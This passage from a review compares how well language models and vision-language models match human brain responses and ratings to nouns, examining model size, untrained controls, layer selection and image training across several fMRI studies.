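Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this claim in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, using untrained models as a control. They first reproduced the size trend in three of five data sets, using 25 trained models. The data sets covered reading times, eye movements and fMRI. They then used the Pythia family of models, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They compared each finished model with its untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random parameters.

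The untrained copies also improved with size in four of the five data sets. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but it mixes recent words together in thousands of arbitrary ways, and a regression can pick out the mixtures that happen to track the responses. To measure what training had added, the researchers subtracted each untrained score from the trained one at four depths in each model, which gave 20 tests across the five data sets. In 14 of the tests, the contribution of training shrank significantly as models grew. In three of the data sets, including both sets of fMRI scans, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

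Lin and colleagues checked whether the large models were already so close to the noise ceiling that training had little room to help, and found most scores well below the ceiling in two data sets. Their result on training is a serious problem for claims that rest on regression, including part of Li and colleagues' evidence, since all fourteen of Li and colleagues' models were trained. It is less of a problem for RSA, which fits no weights. It also comes from connected text, where an untrained network can pick up information that a list of single nouns doesn't provide, such as a word's position in the sentence.

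AlKhamissi and colleagues dealt with vector length differently. From each of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they selected the 128 units that responded most selectively to language. With the number of features fixed, model size no longer reliably predicted the match to brain responses. In all the models, the match rose sharply during training, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then levelled off or declined. The models went on improving at reasoning and knowledge of the world for the rest of their 300 billion tokens. If the match measured understanding, one would expect it to keep rising too.

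Ren and colleagues had found that RSA scores rose gradually over ten stages of another model's training. The choice of measure may explain the difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether each measure could distinguish a model reading the real text from a model reading random tokens, and RSA separated the two less clearly than regression did.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the trend levels off. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted the responses as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, and in one family the average difference between 3 and 14 billion was 0.000. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. Compressing the models damaged their ability to handle grammar and the connections between sentences, but mostly left the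 brain predictions intact. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain between 7 and 14 billion parameters. It covered six models and 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between models and fMRI responses remain after the models' vectors are compressed to fewer dimensions. This makes it less likely that the correlations are a product of the vectors having many dimensions, but it doesn't show that they are stronger in larger models.

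Reporting only the best layer favours deeper models, which can also create a false trend. Li and colleagues' smallest model has two layers and their largest has 48. Suppose that neither model had any relation to the brain and that each layer's score varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the layers were independent, the best layer's score would average 0.011 in the smallest model and 0.045 in the largest. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller.

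Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out both effects mathematically and proposed a correction. They shuffle the items, recalculate the score with the same search for the best layer, and count only what exceeds the shuffled results. When they applied this correction to the related claim that image and language networks grow more alike as they get larger, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that take in the whole space. The remaining convergence was in which items are nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

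Gröger and colleagues compared networks with each other and not with brains. If the same holds for brains, it would support Li and colleagues' choice of nearness as the relation to compare, but only in a weak sense. "Saw" might be among the nearest neighbours of "hammer" in both a model and a brain, even if how much closer it is than "lettuce" differs between them. An RDM contains this second kind of information.

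## Text-only and image-trained models on the same nouns

Larger models usually have longer vectors, more layers and more training text, so comparing models of different sizes can't easily show which of these matters. Bavaresco and Fernández instead compared five models that share one network design and differ mainly in whether they were trained on text alone, text with images, or text with sound. They used the scans from Fernandino and colleagues' second study, in which 36 people read 320 nouns, half naming objects and half naming events.

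Researchers commonly expect training on images to help a model match brain responses to concrete nouns. BERT has processed only the word "hammer", whereas a model trained on captioned photographs has probably also processed pictures of hammers. If the brain's representation of a hammer draws on seeing and using one, the second model should match the brain better. It should also be closer to Exp48, a set of ratings of 48 aspects of experience that had matched brain responses to these nouns better than word2vec and GloVe.

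### Five models built on BERT

Google trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Its training tasks were to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original document. The text networks of the other four models started as BERT and were then trained further.

For SimCSE, that further training also used only text. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, wanted better vectors for whole sentences, and used a million sentences from Wikipedia. Their method was contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They ran each sentence through the network twice, each time randomly switching off a tenth of its internal values, so the two vectors came out slightly different. Those two vectors are the matching pair, and the other sentences in the same training batch provide the mismatches. For sentence i,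 with vectors h_i and h_i′, training reduces this quantity:

−ln [ e^(sim(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j e^(sim(h_i, h_j′)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum covers every sentence in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how much a similar but different sentence adds to the quantity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the batch has two sentences, and the two vectors of one sentence have a similarity of 0.8. If its similarity to the other sentence is 0.7, the quantity is 0.31. If that similarity falls to 0.3, the quantity drops to 0.007. Training reduces this quantity, so it pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.

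*MCSE* (Zhang, Mosbach and colleagues, 2022) kept this task and added one with photographs. A separate image network, which stayed unchanged, turns each photograph into a vector. The second task uses the same formula, but it matches each caption with its photograph and treats the other photographs in the batch as mismatches. Bavaresco and Fernández tested a version trained on the million Wikipedia sentences and about 83,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO collection.

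CLAP does the same with sound. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained it to match recordings of human activities, natural sounds and audio effects with written descriptions (*Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*). Unlike MCSE, CLAP was not also trained on a text-only task.

VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) continues BERT's style of training, rather than using contrastive training, on about 100,000 MS-COCO photographs with five captions each. During training, the model fills in hidden words in a caption, using the remaining words and the regions of the photograph that an object detector has picked out. It also judges whether a second caption belongs to the same photograph or a random one.

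Bavaresco and Fernández chose SimCSE, MCSE and CLAP because they share BERT's design and a contrastive training task. They added BERT and VisualBERT for reference. Comparing MCSE with SimCSE, and VisualBERT with BERT, directly tests what training on images adds. All five models have 12 layers and 768 numbers per word, so none benefits from longer vectors or from more layers to choose from. The researchers gave every model only text because the people in the scanner had seen only words.

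The tests don't fully isolate the effect of the images, because MCSE and VisualBERT also trained on the captions, whose language differs from that of books and encyclopedias. Zhang and colleagues had a control for this, a version of SimCSE trained on Wikipedia plus the same captions without the photographs. Bavaresco and Fernández used the version trained on Wikipedia alone, so a gap between SimCSE and MCSE could come from either the captions or the photographs.

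### From "hammer" to one correlation

Bavaresco and Fernández put each noun into five neutral sentences, such as "The post was about the hammer" and "Everyone was talking about the hammer". BERT splits some words into pieces, so they averaged the vectors for the noun's pieces, then averaged over the five sentences to get one vector per noun for each layer.

They then averaged the vectors from the three layers that individually matched best, which could be different layers for the brain and for Exp48. Choosing layers this way inflates the scores a little, but about equally for all five models.

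For the brain data, they calculated cosine distances within the semantic network for each participant and averaged the 36 representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) into one. The final score is the Spearman correlation between the 51,040 off-diagonal elements of this RDM and those of the model's RDM.

Bavaresco and Fernández used a single RDM averaged across the 36 participants, so they could not repeat Fernandino and colleagues' test of whether one model beat another consistently from person to person. Averaging also makes the correlations larger than those in the original study, so they recalculated the correlations for word2vec and GloVe in the same way for comparison.

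### What the models matched

| Model | Further training after BERT | Correlation with Exp48 | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | text | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | text and images | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VisualBERT | text and images | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CLAP | text and sound | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GloVe | (not built on BERT) | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| word2vec | (not built on BERT) | 0.42 | 0.125 |
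| Exp48 | (human ratings) | | 0.27 |

Each image-trained model matched both brain responses and human ratings of experience less well than its text-only counterpart. Bavaresco and Fernández report that all the differences between their five models are significant. The gap of 0.01 between BERT and SimCSE can be significant only if the test treats word pairs as independent observations, so the order of those two models is doubtful. The drop from BERT to VisualBERT is much larger.

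None of the models comes close to a perfect match. If the noise ceilings that Fernandino and colleagues found in individual brain areas also hold for the semantic network, a perfect model would reach a little under 0.8 on the averaged RDM. BERT would then reach about 30% of that ceiling and Exp48 about 35%.

CLAP's score is strange because its text network started out as BERT, yet after training with sound even its three best layers had no relation to the brain responses (p = 0.70). Bavaresco and Fernández suggest two reasons, the small amount of audio data and the lack of a text-only task that might have preserved what BERT had learned. They report 633,526 pairs of recordings and descriptions, but the amount may have been far smaller. Wu and colleagues used RoBERTa, not BERT, for their runs on that collection, and they report results for the BERT version only after training on about 55,000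 pairs. A fault in extracting the vectors would also produce a score of zero, so the score is weak evidence about whether sound helps a model represent nouns.

Bavaresco and Fernández also tested whether the image-trained models' distances predicted anything about the brain's distances that those of their text-only counterparts did not. They removed from MCSE's distances whatever SimCSE's could predict, and the remaining correlation with the brain was 0.00 (p = 0.60). VisualBERT's correlation after removing BERT was also 0.00 (p = 0.66). This is firmer evidence than the ranking, because treating the pairs as independent makes false positives more likely, and the test still found no effect.

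The same method showed that BERT and SimCSE capture information related to brain responses that Exp48 does not. Both kept more than 40% of their correlation with the brain after the researchers removed Exp48's contribution. MCSE and VisualBERT each kept a correlation of 0.06, which is 32% of MCSE's original score and 50% of VisualBERT's. These remaining correlations probably come from text as well, since neither model had any correlation left once its text-only counterpart's contribution was removed.

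This differs from Fernandino and colleagues' study, where word2vec and GloVe added nothing measurable to Exp48. BERT correlates at 0.23 with the brain and 0.53 with Exp48, and Exp48 correlates at 0.27 with the brain. By the standard semipartial correlation formula, BERT's correlation with the brain after removing what it shares with Exp48 should be (0.23 − 0.53 × 0.27)/√(1 − 0.53²), or about 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.02 for GloVe and 0.01 for word2vec. The earlier finding that text adds nothing to experience was therefore partly due to the use of two older text models.

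Exp48 still has the highest score, and the same formula suggests that it would keep about 0.17 after removing BERT. So the ratings and the text model overlap a good deal, but each contains information about the brain's distances that the other lacks. BERT's additional information could just be a cleaner measure of something the ratings capture roughly, such as a noun's category.

### The concrete nouns on their own

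The overall ranking doesn't hold for the 160 object nouns, such as animals, tools, foods and vehicles. On these, BERT, SimCSE, MCSE and VisualBERT did not differ significantly, and Exp48 matched the brain significantly better than the models did. On the 160 event nouns, the ranking was the same as on the full list (BERT, SimCSE, MCSE, VisualBERT), and BERT matched the brain better than Exp48.

For object nouns like "hammer", the experiment doesn't show that training on images makes a model either more or less brain-like, although these are the nouns where one would most expect images to help. Bavaresco and Fernández cite average concreteness ratings of 4.9 for the object half of the nouns and 3.6 for the event half. According to Bavaresco and colleagues, several studies of human judgments did find an advantage for image-trained models, but only for pairs of concrete words. In the brain data,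 the gap between text-only and image-trained models was smaller for concrete nouns, but image-trained models did not gain an advantage.

Bavaresco and Fernández also tested only the two pairs of counterparts on the object nouns, which requires a milder correction for multiple tests. The text-only SimCSE then matched brain responses significantly better than the image-trained MCSE, while BERT and VisualBERT still didn't differ. This is weak evidence for an advantage of text-only training, because the result depends on how many comparisons the researchers correct for and the test is already lenient. Bavaresco and colleagues later summarised the study as showing an advantage for language-only models "even on a subset of more concrete nouns", which is stronger than this result supports.

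Of the 51,040 pairs in the full-list RDM, 25,600 compare an object with an event, such as "hammer" with "wedding". These pairs drop out when the researchers analyse objects and events separately, so a model could do well on the full list partly by placing objects far from events. VisualBERT scored about half as high as BERT on the full list but no worse on objects, so its shortfall must come from the events, the mixed pairs, or both.

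### Why events match better

Every model except VisualBERT matched the brain significantly better on events than on objects. Bavaresco and Fernández point to Fernandino and colleagues, who found the same pattern in their own models and explained that distances between brain responses vary more among events than among objects.

That variation also raises the noise ceiling for events, but the ceiling alone probably doesn't explain much of the gap in Bavaresco and Fernández's scores. The ceilings of 0.17 for events and 0.14 for objects apply to one person's RDM, and averaging 36 people cancels most of the noise in both halves. Based on these figures, a perfect model would reach roughly 0.80 on the averaged RDM for events and 0.76 for objects. If nothing else differed, a model that scored 0.20 on objects would score about 0.21 on events.

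The pattern of distances between nouns in the brain data seems to matter more. Social events and acts of communication form tight groups in that data, so a model that puts weddings near parties and speeches near debates will get many of the distances in the right order. The brain data separated object categories less clearly, so a model gains less by keeping tools apart from animals.

Fernandino describes a later analysis, also with 320 words, in which researchers trained an encoding model with 65 features on people's brain responses to objects alone. The model could then identify events from brain activity, and a model trained on events could identify objects. Objects and events thus seem to share a code based on the same features, though some brain areas carry more information about one kind than the other. This counts against another possible explanation for why a text model does so well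 on events, that the brain stores them in a more word-like form. Text could still make a small extra contribution for events, which would fit the weak correlation that GloVe kept for events in Fernandino and colleagues' study.

VisualBERT is probably the exception because it was trained on captions, which describe what is visible in a photograph and so suit "hammer" better than "growling". Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that the language of captions shifts a model's representations towards concrete meanings. They read the smaller gap on objects as a sign that image-trained models learn better representations for objects than for events. But the extra training could also have made the representations of event nouns worse and left those of object nouns about as good as BERT's. Bavaresco and Fernández computed partial correlations only for the full list of nouns, so they could have missed a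 small contribution from images to the object nouns.

### Captions and CLIP

Neutral sentences such as "People know about the hammer" are unlike image captions, so they might put the image-trained models at a disadvantage. Bavaresco and Fernández therefore wrote new sentences in the style of MS-COCO, such as "A woman is using a hammer" and "A hammer is lying on the ground" for tools, "A woman is eating a lettuce" for foods, and "Many people are trying to shelter from a hurricane" for negative events. All four models matched brain responses better with these sentences than with the neutral ones, but the text-only models still matched them better than the image-trained models did.

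The researchers conclude that a more specific context helps every model. A less interesting explanation for the rise in scores is that each of the eight categories had its own set of sentences. The vectors for "hammer" and "saw" both absorb something from "using", while the vector for "lettuce" absorbs something from "eating". The sentences thus supply part of the category structure that the models would otherwise have had to learn. The check is still valid for ranking the models, since the sentences gave the image-trained models the same help.

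Another possibility is that images come too late when a model has already finished its main training on text. OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the start. Its text network correlated at 0.14 with the brain and 0.41 with Exp48, so it did no better on the brain data than GloVe and worse than MCSE. This makes timing a less likely explanation, but CLIP also never had BERT's training on books and Wikipedia, and that lack could explain its low score as much as any failure of images to help.

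Training with images does improve other kinds of match with people, such as agreement with their ratings of how similar two sentences are. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT's vectors correlated with these ratings at 0.57 on average, SimCSE trained on Wikipedia and captions at 0.75, and MCSE, which was also trained on images, at 0.77. When they paired captions with the wrong photographs in a smaller test, MCSE's advantage over SimCSE disappeared, which shows that the content of the images mattered.

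On the brain data the order is reversed, with BERT first and MCSE behind SimCSE. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that contrastive training improves the vector for the whole sentence and may weaken what BERT had learned about single words. That could explain the small drop from BERT to SimCSE, but not the larger drop from SimCSE to MCSE, since both had contrastive training.

### Older models and isolated words

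The models in this experiment date from 2019 to 2022. Bavaresco and Fernández left out newer conversational vision-language models such as LLaVA, Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL because their many training stages make a controlled comparison difficult. Preliminary results from their own group suggested that such models match brain responses less well than older ones, despite performing better on practical tasks. The experiment therefore tests only a few ways of adding images to BERT, and a better method could give a different result.

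Exp48 may also be a poor measure of what models learn from images, since it leaves out actual colours and shapes and includes aspects such as time and pleasantness that a photograph may not convey. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that image-trained models may pick up lower-level features that the ratings miss. This could explain why these models have lower correlations with Exp48, but not why they have lower correlations with brain responses, which are not limited to what the 48 ratings measure.

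The choice of brain region is a better explanation. The photograph-based model that Anderson and colleagues tested in 2015 did best in visual areas, but Bavaresco and Fernández looked only at the semantic network, where any visual detail that an image-trained model shares with the visual cortex would have been unlikely to appear.

The participants may also have pictured little, since they saw each noun alone and only briefly. Bavaresco and Fernández cite the psychologist Rolf Zwaan's observation that context determines how much perceptual detail people imagine when they understand language. Seeing only the word "hammer" may call up little of what a hammer looks like, and a model trained on photographs of hammers would then have no advantage. Bavaresco and colleagues did find an advantage for image-trained models in scans of people who had read words in sentences or seen them with pictures.

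## Nouns shown with pictures or in sentences

In the 2025 comparison, people in the scanner saw each noun on its own. Bavaresco and colleagues (final version 2026) used scans of people who had seen each word in a sentence or with a picture. They report in their abstract that vision-language models did better than their language-only counterparts in both conditions. The scores clearly support this for pictures, but only partly for sentences.

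### One word from each part of the vocabulary

The scans come from an earlier project, *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, in which Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a program to work out from brain activity what a person is reading. Scanning people's responses to every word would take too long, so they looked for a short list of words that covered as many kinds of meaning as possible. They took the GloVe vectors of about 30,000 common words and used a clustering program to sort them into 200 groups. They dropped 20 groups that made little sense and picked one representative word by hand from each of the other 180.

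The list has 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 29 adjectives and adverbs, and one function word. It includes "tool" but not "hammer" or "saw". The nouns range from concrete ones such as "bird", "table" and "camera" to abstract ones such as "ignorance" and "obligation". The adverbs include "willingly" and "argumentatively".

Sixteen people took part in three two-hour sessions. In one session each word appeared in bold in a sentence, such as "The bird flew around the cage". In another it appeared with a picture, and in the third in a "word cloud" with five related words, which for "bird" included "nest" and "beak". Participants had three seconds to think about the word's meaning in that context, followed by a two-second break. Each word had six sentences and six pictures, although some participants saw only four or five of them.

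Pereira and colleagues trained their program to predict a word's GloVe vector from the brain response, then tested it on new words with a matching test like the one from 2008. Mean accuracy was 0.73 for pictures, 0.69 for sentences and 0.64 for word clouds, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The result was significant in all 16 people for pictures, ten for sentences and seven for word clouds. *Does the brain represent words?* points out that a program could pass such a test by picking up grammar or broad category relations, since word vectors contain those too. That is a real possibility here because the word list mixes nouns, verbs and adverbs.

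### Ten models

Bavaresco and colleagues used the sentence and picture sessions to test six vision-language models, two from each of three families, and four language-only models.

Contrastive models (CLIP and ALIGN) learn to match pictures with captions, as MCSE does, using separate networks for images and text. Vision-language encoders (VisualBERT and LXMERT) use an object detector to find objects in a picture, then use one network to relate them to the words. Generative models (IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT) connect an image network to an already trained language model through a small adaptor, so the language model can write about pictures.

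The language-only models are BERT, Mistral, Llama3 and GloVe. IDEFICS2 contains Mistral and LLaVA contains Llama3, so each can be compared fairly directly with its language model. VisualBERT started as BERT, but LXMERT and ALIGN trained BERT-style text networks from scratch on different text. A gap between either of them and BERT could come from the text as easily as from the images. CLIP has no counterpart among the four language-only models.

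In the sentence condition, every model received the same sentences as the participants, without pictures. The researchers averaged the target word's vector over the six sentences. LXMERT can't run without an image, so they gave it random noise instead. In the picture condition, the vision-language models received the word and the pictures, while the language-only models received just the word.

The rest of the method was RSA on the 16,110 pairs of words, with the participants' RDMs averaged into one. The researchers did this separately for the language network in the left hemisphere and for a visual network, made up of areas that respond to things like places, faces and bodies. These are the correlations for the nine models that have layers, each at its best layer where the researchers compared several:

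| Model | Sentences, language network | Sentences, visual network | Pictures, language network | Pictures, visual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.04 | over 0.30 | 0.25–0.29 |
| ALIGN | 0.02 | 0.02 | over 0.30 | 0.25–0.29 |
| VisualBERT | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| LXMERT | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
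| BERT | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.08 |

### Words in sentences

When the nouns appeared in sentences, VisualBERT and LXMERT matched both brain networks significantly better than BERT did. IDEFICS2 did not significantly outperform Mistral in either network, nor did LLaVA outperform Llama3 or ALIGN outperform BERT. So in the sentence condition, only two of the five pairs support the abstract's claim of an advantage in both conditions.

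Even those two results are uncertain. If only the 180 words count as independent observations, two models must differ by 0.21 for the difference to be significant, and no two models in the sentence condition differ by even half that much. In the language network, the results for LLaVA and Llama3 weren't significantly different from zero even when every word pair counted as an independent observation.

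VisualBERT's best layer was the first of 13. The model has 12 layers, so the first of the 13 must be the starting vector, which the model assigns to a word before taking in the rest of the sentence. VisualBERT's match with the language network declined as it processed the sentence, and was close to zero in the last layers. BERT's match went from 0.02 in its early layers to −0.08 in the last one. Processing the sentences did not make either model's representations more brain-like.

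GloVe did well for such an old model. With sentences, its score in the language network did not differ significantly from those of CLIP, LXMERT, IDEFICS2 and Mistral. With pictures, it had the highest score there of the four language-only models, although its lead over BERT was not significant. Bavaresco and colleagues suspect that the choice of words helped, since the 180 words came from GloVe's own clusters. The sentences may have helped too, because about 93% of them contained another typical word from the target's cluster. A reader's response to "bird" is therefore partly a response to words close to "bird" in GloVe. But taking only one word from each cluster removes close pairs like "hammer" and "saw", which are the easiest for a word vector to get right.

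### Removing what the text-only model already had

A vision-language model might match the brain only because of what it inherited from its text-only counterpart. To check this for the sentence condition, Bavaresco and colleagues calculated each vision-language model's semipartial correlation with the brain, controlling for its counterpart. In the language network, this control significantly lowered the correlation for IDEFICS2 but changed it little for the other models. The researchers conclude that the other models' match with the language network came from their training on images and text together.

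However, the text-only models correlated so weakly with the brain responses that removing their contribution could change little. If the distances in VisualBERT and BERT correlate at 0.5, the semipartial formula gives VisualBERT a correlation of (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02)/√(1 − 0.5²) after removing BERT, which is still 0.10. With the 2025 scores for the same two models, 0.12 for VisualBERT and 0.23 for BERT, the same overlap leaves about 0.01, close to the 0.00 that Bavaresco and Fernández found. So VisualBERT may have passed this test in one study and failed it in the other only because BERT did so much worse on the sentence data. The test does show that BERT doesn't account for VisualBERT's match to the brain responses, but it shows nothing about LLaVA, whose correlation was only 0.01 to begin with.

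In the visual network, both IDEFICS2 and LLaVA lost a significant part of their correlation. Mistral and Llama3 must therefore have contained some of the relevant information before any training on images. This fits poorly with the abstract, which names IDEFICS2 and LXMERT as models that learned more human-like concepts from their training. The evidence for that claim comes from the picture condition.

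### Words with pictures

Scores were much higher with pictures, and every vision-language model beat its counterpart in both networks. Some of these gaps are large enough to hold even under the stricter count of 180 observations, such as VisualBERT's 0.48 against BERT's 0.08 in the visual network.

But the comparison was unequal, because the vision-language models received the pictures that the participants had seen, while BERT, Mistral and Llama3 received a single word. In the language network, Llama3's correlation was negative at every layer.

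The highest score in the study, VisualBERT's 0.48, probably comes mostly from the pictures rather than the words. It came from the first entry again, where the network has not yet combined the word with the picture. A word's starting vector is the same with or without a picture, yet VisualBERT's score fell sharply when the researchers removed the pictures. Most of the 0.48 must therefore come from a match between the object detector's description of the pictures and responses in the visual areas of people looking at the same images.

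In a second check, Bavaresco and colleagues gave every model only the word, so that all the models had the same input, and compared the results with the same brain responses to words with pictures. The scores of CLIP, ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA dropped sharply, while those of LXMERT (which again received random noise as its image) and IDEFICS2 hardly changed.

LXMERT now matched both networks significantly better than every other model. VisualBERT still did better than all the language-only models, and IDEFICS2 still did better than Mistral. But ALIGN did worse than BERT in both networks, and LLaVA did worse than Llama3 in the visual network. CLIP and LLaVA were both trained on enormous numbers of images, so exposure to images can't be enough by itself to improve the match.

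This is the study's best evidence that some models learn something brain-like from images, because the result no longer depends on which models were given the picture. But the participants had still seen the pictures. The photographs for "doctor", "student" and "lady" presumably all showed people, which would make the responses to those words similar in brain areas that react to faces and bodies. A model that has learned which words go with pictures of people could match that similarity, which would be little evidence of how anyone represents "doctor" when reading it.

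The generative models are the most recent and by far the best at practical tasks, but they did worse than the older vision-language encoders in most comparisons. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce the next word may make its vectors for individual words less informative. An earlier version of the study, *Modelling Multimodal Integration in Human Concept Processing with Vision-and-Language Models* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024), also compared the models with people's judgments of how similar words are. With one exception, the models that agreed well with these judgments did not match the brain well.

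### Regions that respond to the concept

The language and visual networks may not be the best places to look for the meaning of a noun. When Pereira and colleagues picked the 5,000 voxels per person that were most useful to their program, 21% were in the language network, 19% were in the visual network, and the other 60% were elsewhere.

Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used all three sessions to search for voxels that respond to a concept however it appears. For each voxel they made three lists of 180 numbers, holding its average response to each concept in sentences (S), pictures (P) and word clouds (W). They then averaged the correlations between the lists:

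C = [r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P)] / 3

They call C the voxel's semantic consistency. A voxel has a high C if it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three sessions, and is equally consistent for the other concepts. If its three correlations were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, C would be 0.3.

The researchers tested each voxel by shuffling the concepts separately in two halves of the data, and kept the voxels that passed in both. They used data from 17 people, including two whom Pereira and colleagues had excluded, and left out one other participant. Three regions of the left hemisphere stood out, in the upper temporal lobe, the inferior frontal lobe and the underside of the temporal lobe. Each region has between 646 and 975 voxels, but in most participants only 10 to 20 of them passed.

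Ryskina and colleagues then trained regressions to predict brain responses from 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters, including four versions of GPT-2, six of the language-only Qwen2.5, and four vision-language models. Across 360 areas covering the whole cortex, the models better predicted the responses of areas that responded more consistently to concepts. The correlation between consistency and prediction accuracy was 0.79 for sentences, 0.74 for word clouds and 0.17 for pictures. The correlation for pictures was low because the vision-language models also predicted visual areas that respond to images but not consistently to concepts.

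Part of this relation comes from noise, because an area with a clean signal looks more consistent and is easier to predict. After the researchers divided each area's prediction accuracy by its noise ceiling, the correlations fell to 0.46 for sentences, 0.63 for word clouds and 0.02 for pictures.

The region on the underside of the temporal lobe responded slightly less to sentences than to strings of made-up words, so it isn't a language area in the usual sense. Yet the models predicted its more consistent voxels better than its less consistent ones. A voxel's response to language made no difference to how well they predicted it. The researchers take this as a sign that language models may represent concepts in a way that isn't tied to words.

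The consistent responses could have a simpler explanation, because the concept's name was on the screen in all three sessions, in bold in the sentences and word clouds and as a label on the pictures. A voxel that tracked the length of that word, from "do" to "argumentatively", would count as semantically consistent. Just and colleagues found voxels that track word length at the back of the brain, and the region on the underside of the temporal lobe lies next to an area that specialises in printed words. The sentences and word clouds also share many of their other words, so responses to them would agree even in a voxel that responded only to which words were shown.

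Another weakness of the sentence result is that the paper describes dividing the sentences, not the concepts, between training and testing. Each concept has up to six sentences. If sentences about "bird" were in both sets, the regression could learn how a voxel responds to "bird", and consistent voxels would almost necessarily be easier to predict. The word clouds avoid this problem because each concept has only one averaged response, so their figure of 0.63 is more trustworthy.

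Ryskina and colleagues also ran RSA on the three regions. Every model matched the brain responses better than a shuffled baseline did, but larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. When given only text, the vision-language models scored about the same as the language models they were built from (Vicuna for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL). Adding the pictures raised the vision-language models' scores, most in the region on the underside of the temporal lobe. So for generative models, both studies of these scans found that training on images adds little to the match when the model and the reader both have only text.

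### Why the text-only models led in 2025

This study conflicts with the 2025 one over BERT and VisualBERT, which both studies tested. When nouns were shown in sentences, VisualBERT's score in the language network was about the same as in the 2025 study, but BERT's fell from 0.23 to 0.02, which reversed their order.

Noisier scans alone would have lowered both models' scores by roughly the same proportion, so something about the sentence data must have lowered BERT's score in particular.

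Bavaresco and colleagues think context explains the difference between the studies, since a lone noun may not prompt people to picture the thing. The task may also have contributed, because participants in the 2025 data could rate how often they came across a thing without picturing it, whereas Pereira and colleagues asked their participants to think about each word's meaning in context. This would explain why image-trained models gain with context, but not why BERT loses so much.

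The word lists are a better explanation for BERT. The 320 nouns of the 2025 study came in eight groups of 40, and much of a model's score came from separating those groups. The 180 words came from 180 different clusters, so few of them form tight groups. Fifty-two of the 180 aren't nouns, so about half of the 16,110 pairs include at least one verb, adjective, adverb or function word. If BERT's later layers sort words partly by grammatical role, as seems likely for a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, its distances between words could easily differ from the brain's. Bavaresco and colleagues give results only for the whole list, so we can't tell from their study whether image-trained models score highest on the concrete nouns.

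The studies also used different brain regions, with the 2025 study using the broad semantic network and the 2026 study using areas that respond to language or to images. To separate these explanations, a study would need to show the same people the same nouns both alone and in context, which nobody has yet done.

Evidence from ordinary reading suggests that the topic of the text also matters. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 52 people reading 148 sentences from science and technology articles. It compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built from, giving all of them only text. The study predicted brain activity from the models' attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes a new one. Over the whole cortex, the two kinds of model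 performed almost equally well, with differences of no more than 0.0014.

In two of the three pairs, though, the vision-language model did relatively better on sentences whose words people rate as more visual. The effect was small, accounting for 2 to 3% of the variation between sentences. The third pair, Mistral and a version of IDEFICS2, showed no such effect, although IDEFICS2 had beaten Mistral on the words with pictures.

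## What else can produce a match

The distances between nouns can be similar in a model and a brain for reasons that have little to do with what the nouns mean. Some simple property of the words may affect both, or the researchers' method may give a model a high score for something other than what it has learned about words.

### Concrete and abstract words

One such property is concreteness, or how closely a word relates to things people can see and touch. Brain responses to "hammer" and "justice" differ, and so do the words that appear near each word in text. If a list includes both kinds of noun, a model could match brain responses to some extent just by separating concrete nouns from abstract ones.

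*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* tested how much concreteness matters for 40 German nouns. The study collected people's judgments and no brain data. The nouns came from one cluster of related meanings and included eight clearly concrete and eight clearly abstract ones. Forty native speakers looked at three nouns at a time, such as "Körper" (body), "Gesicht" (face) and "Figur" (figure), and picked the odd one out. If someone picked "Gesicht", the researchers counted the other two as similar. The nouns make 9,880 sets of three, and each participant judged 247 of them, so the group covered every set once. Each pair of nouns appeared in 38 sets, which gave the researchers a graded similarity for every pair.

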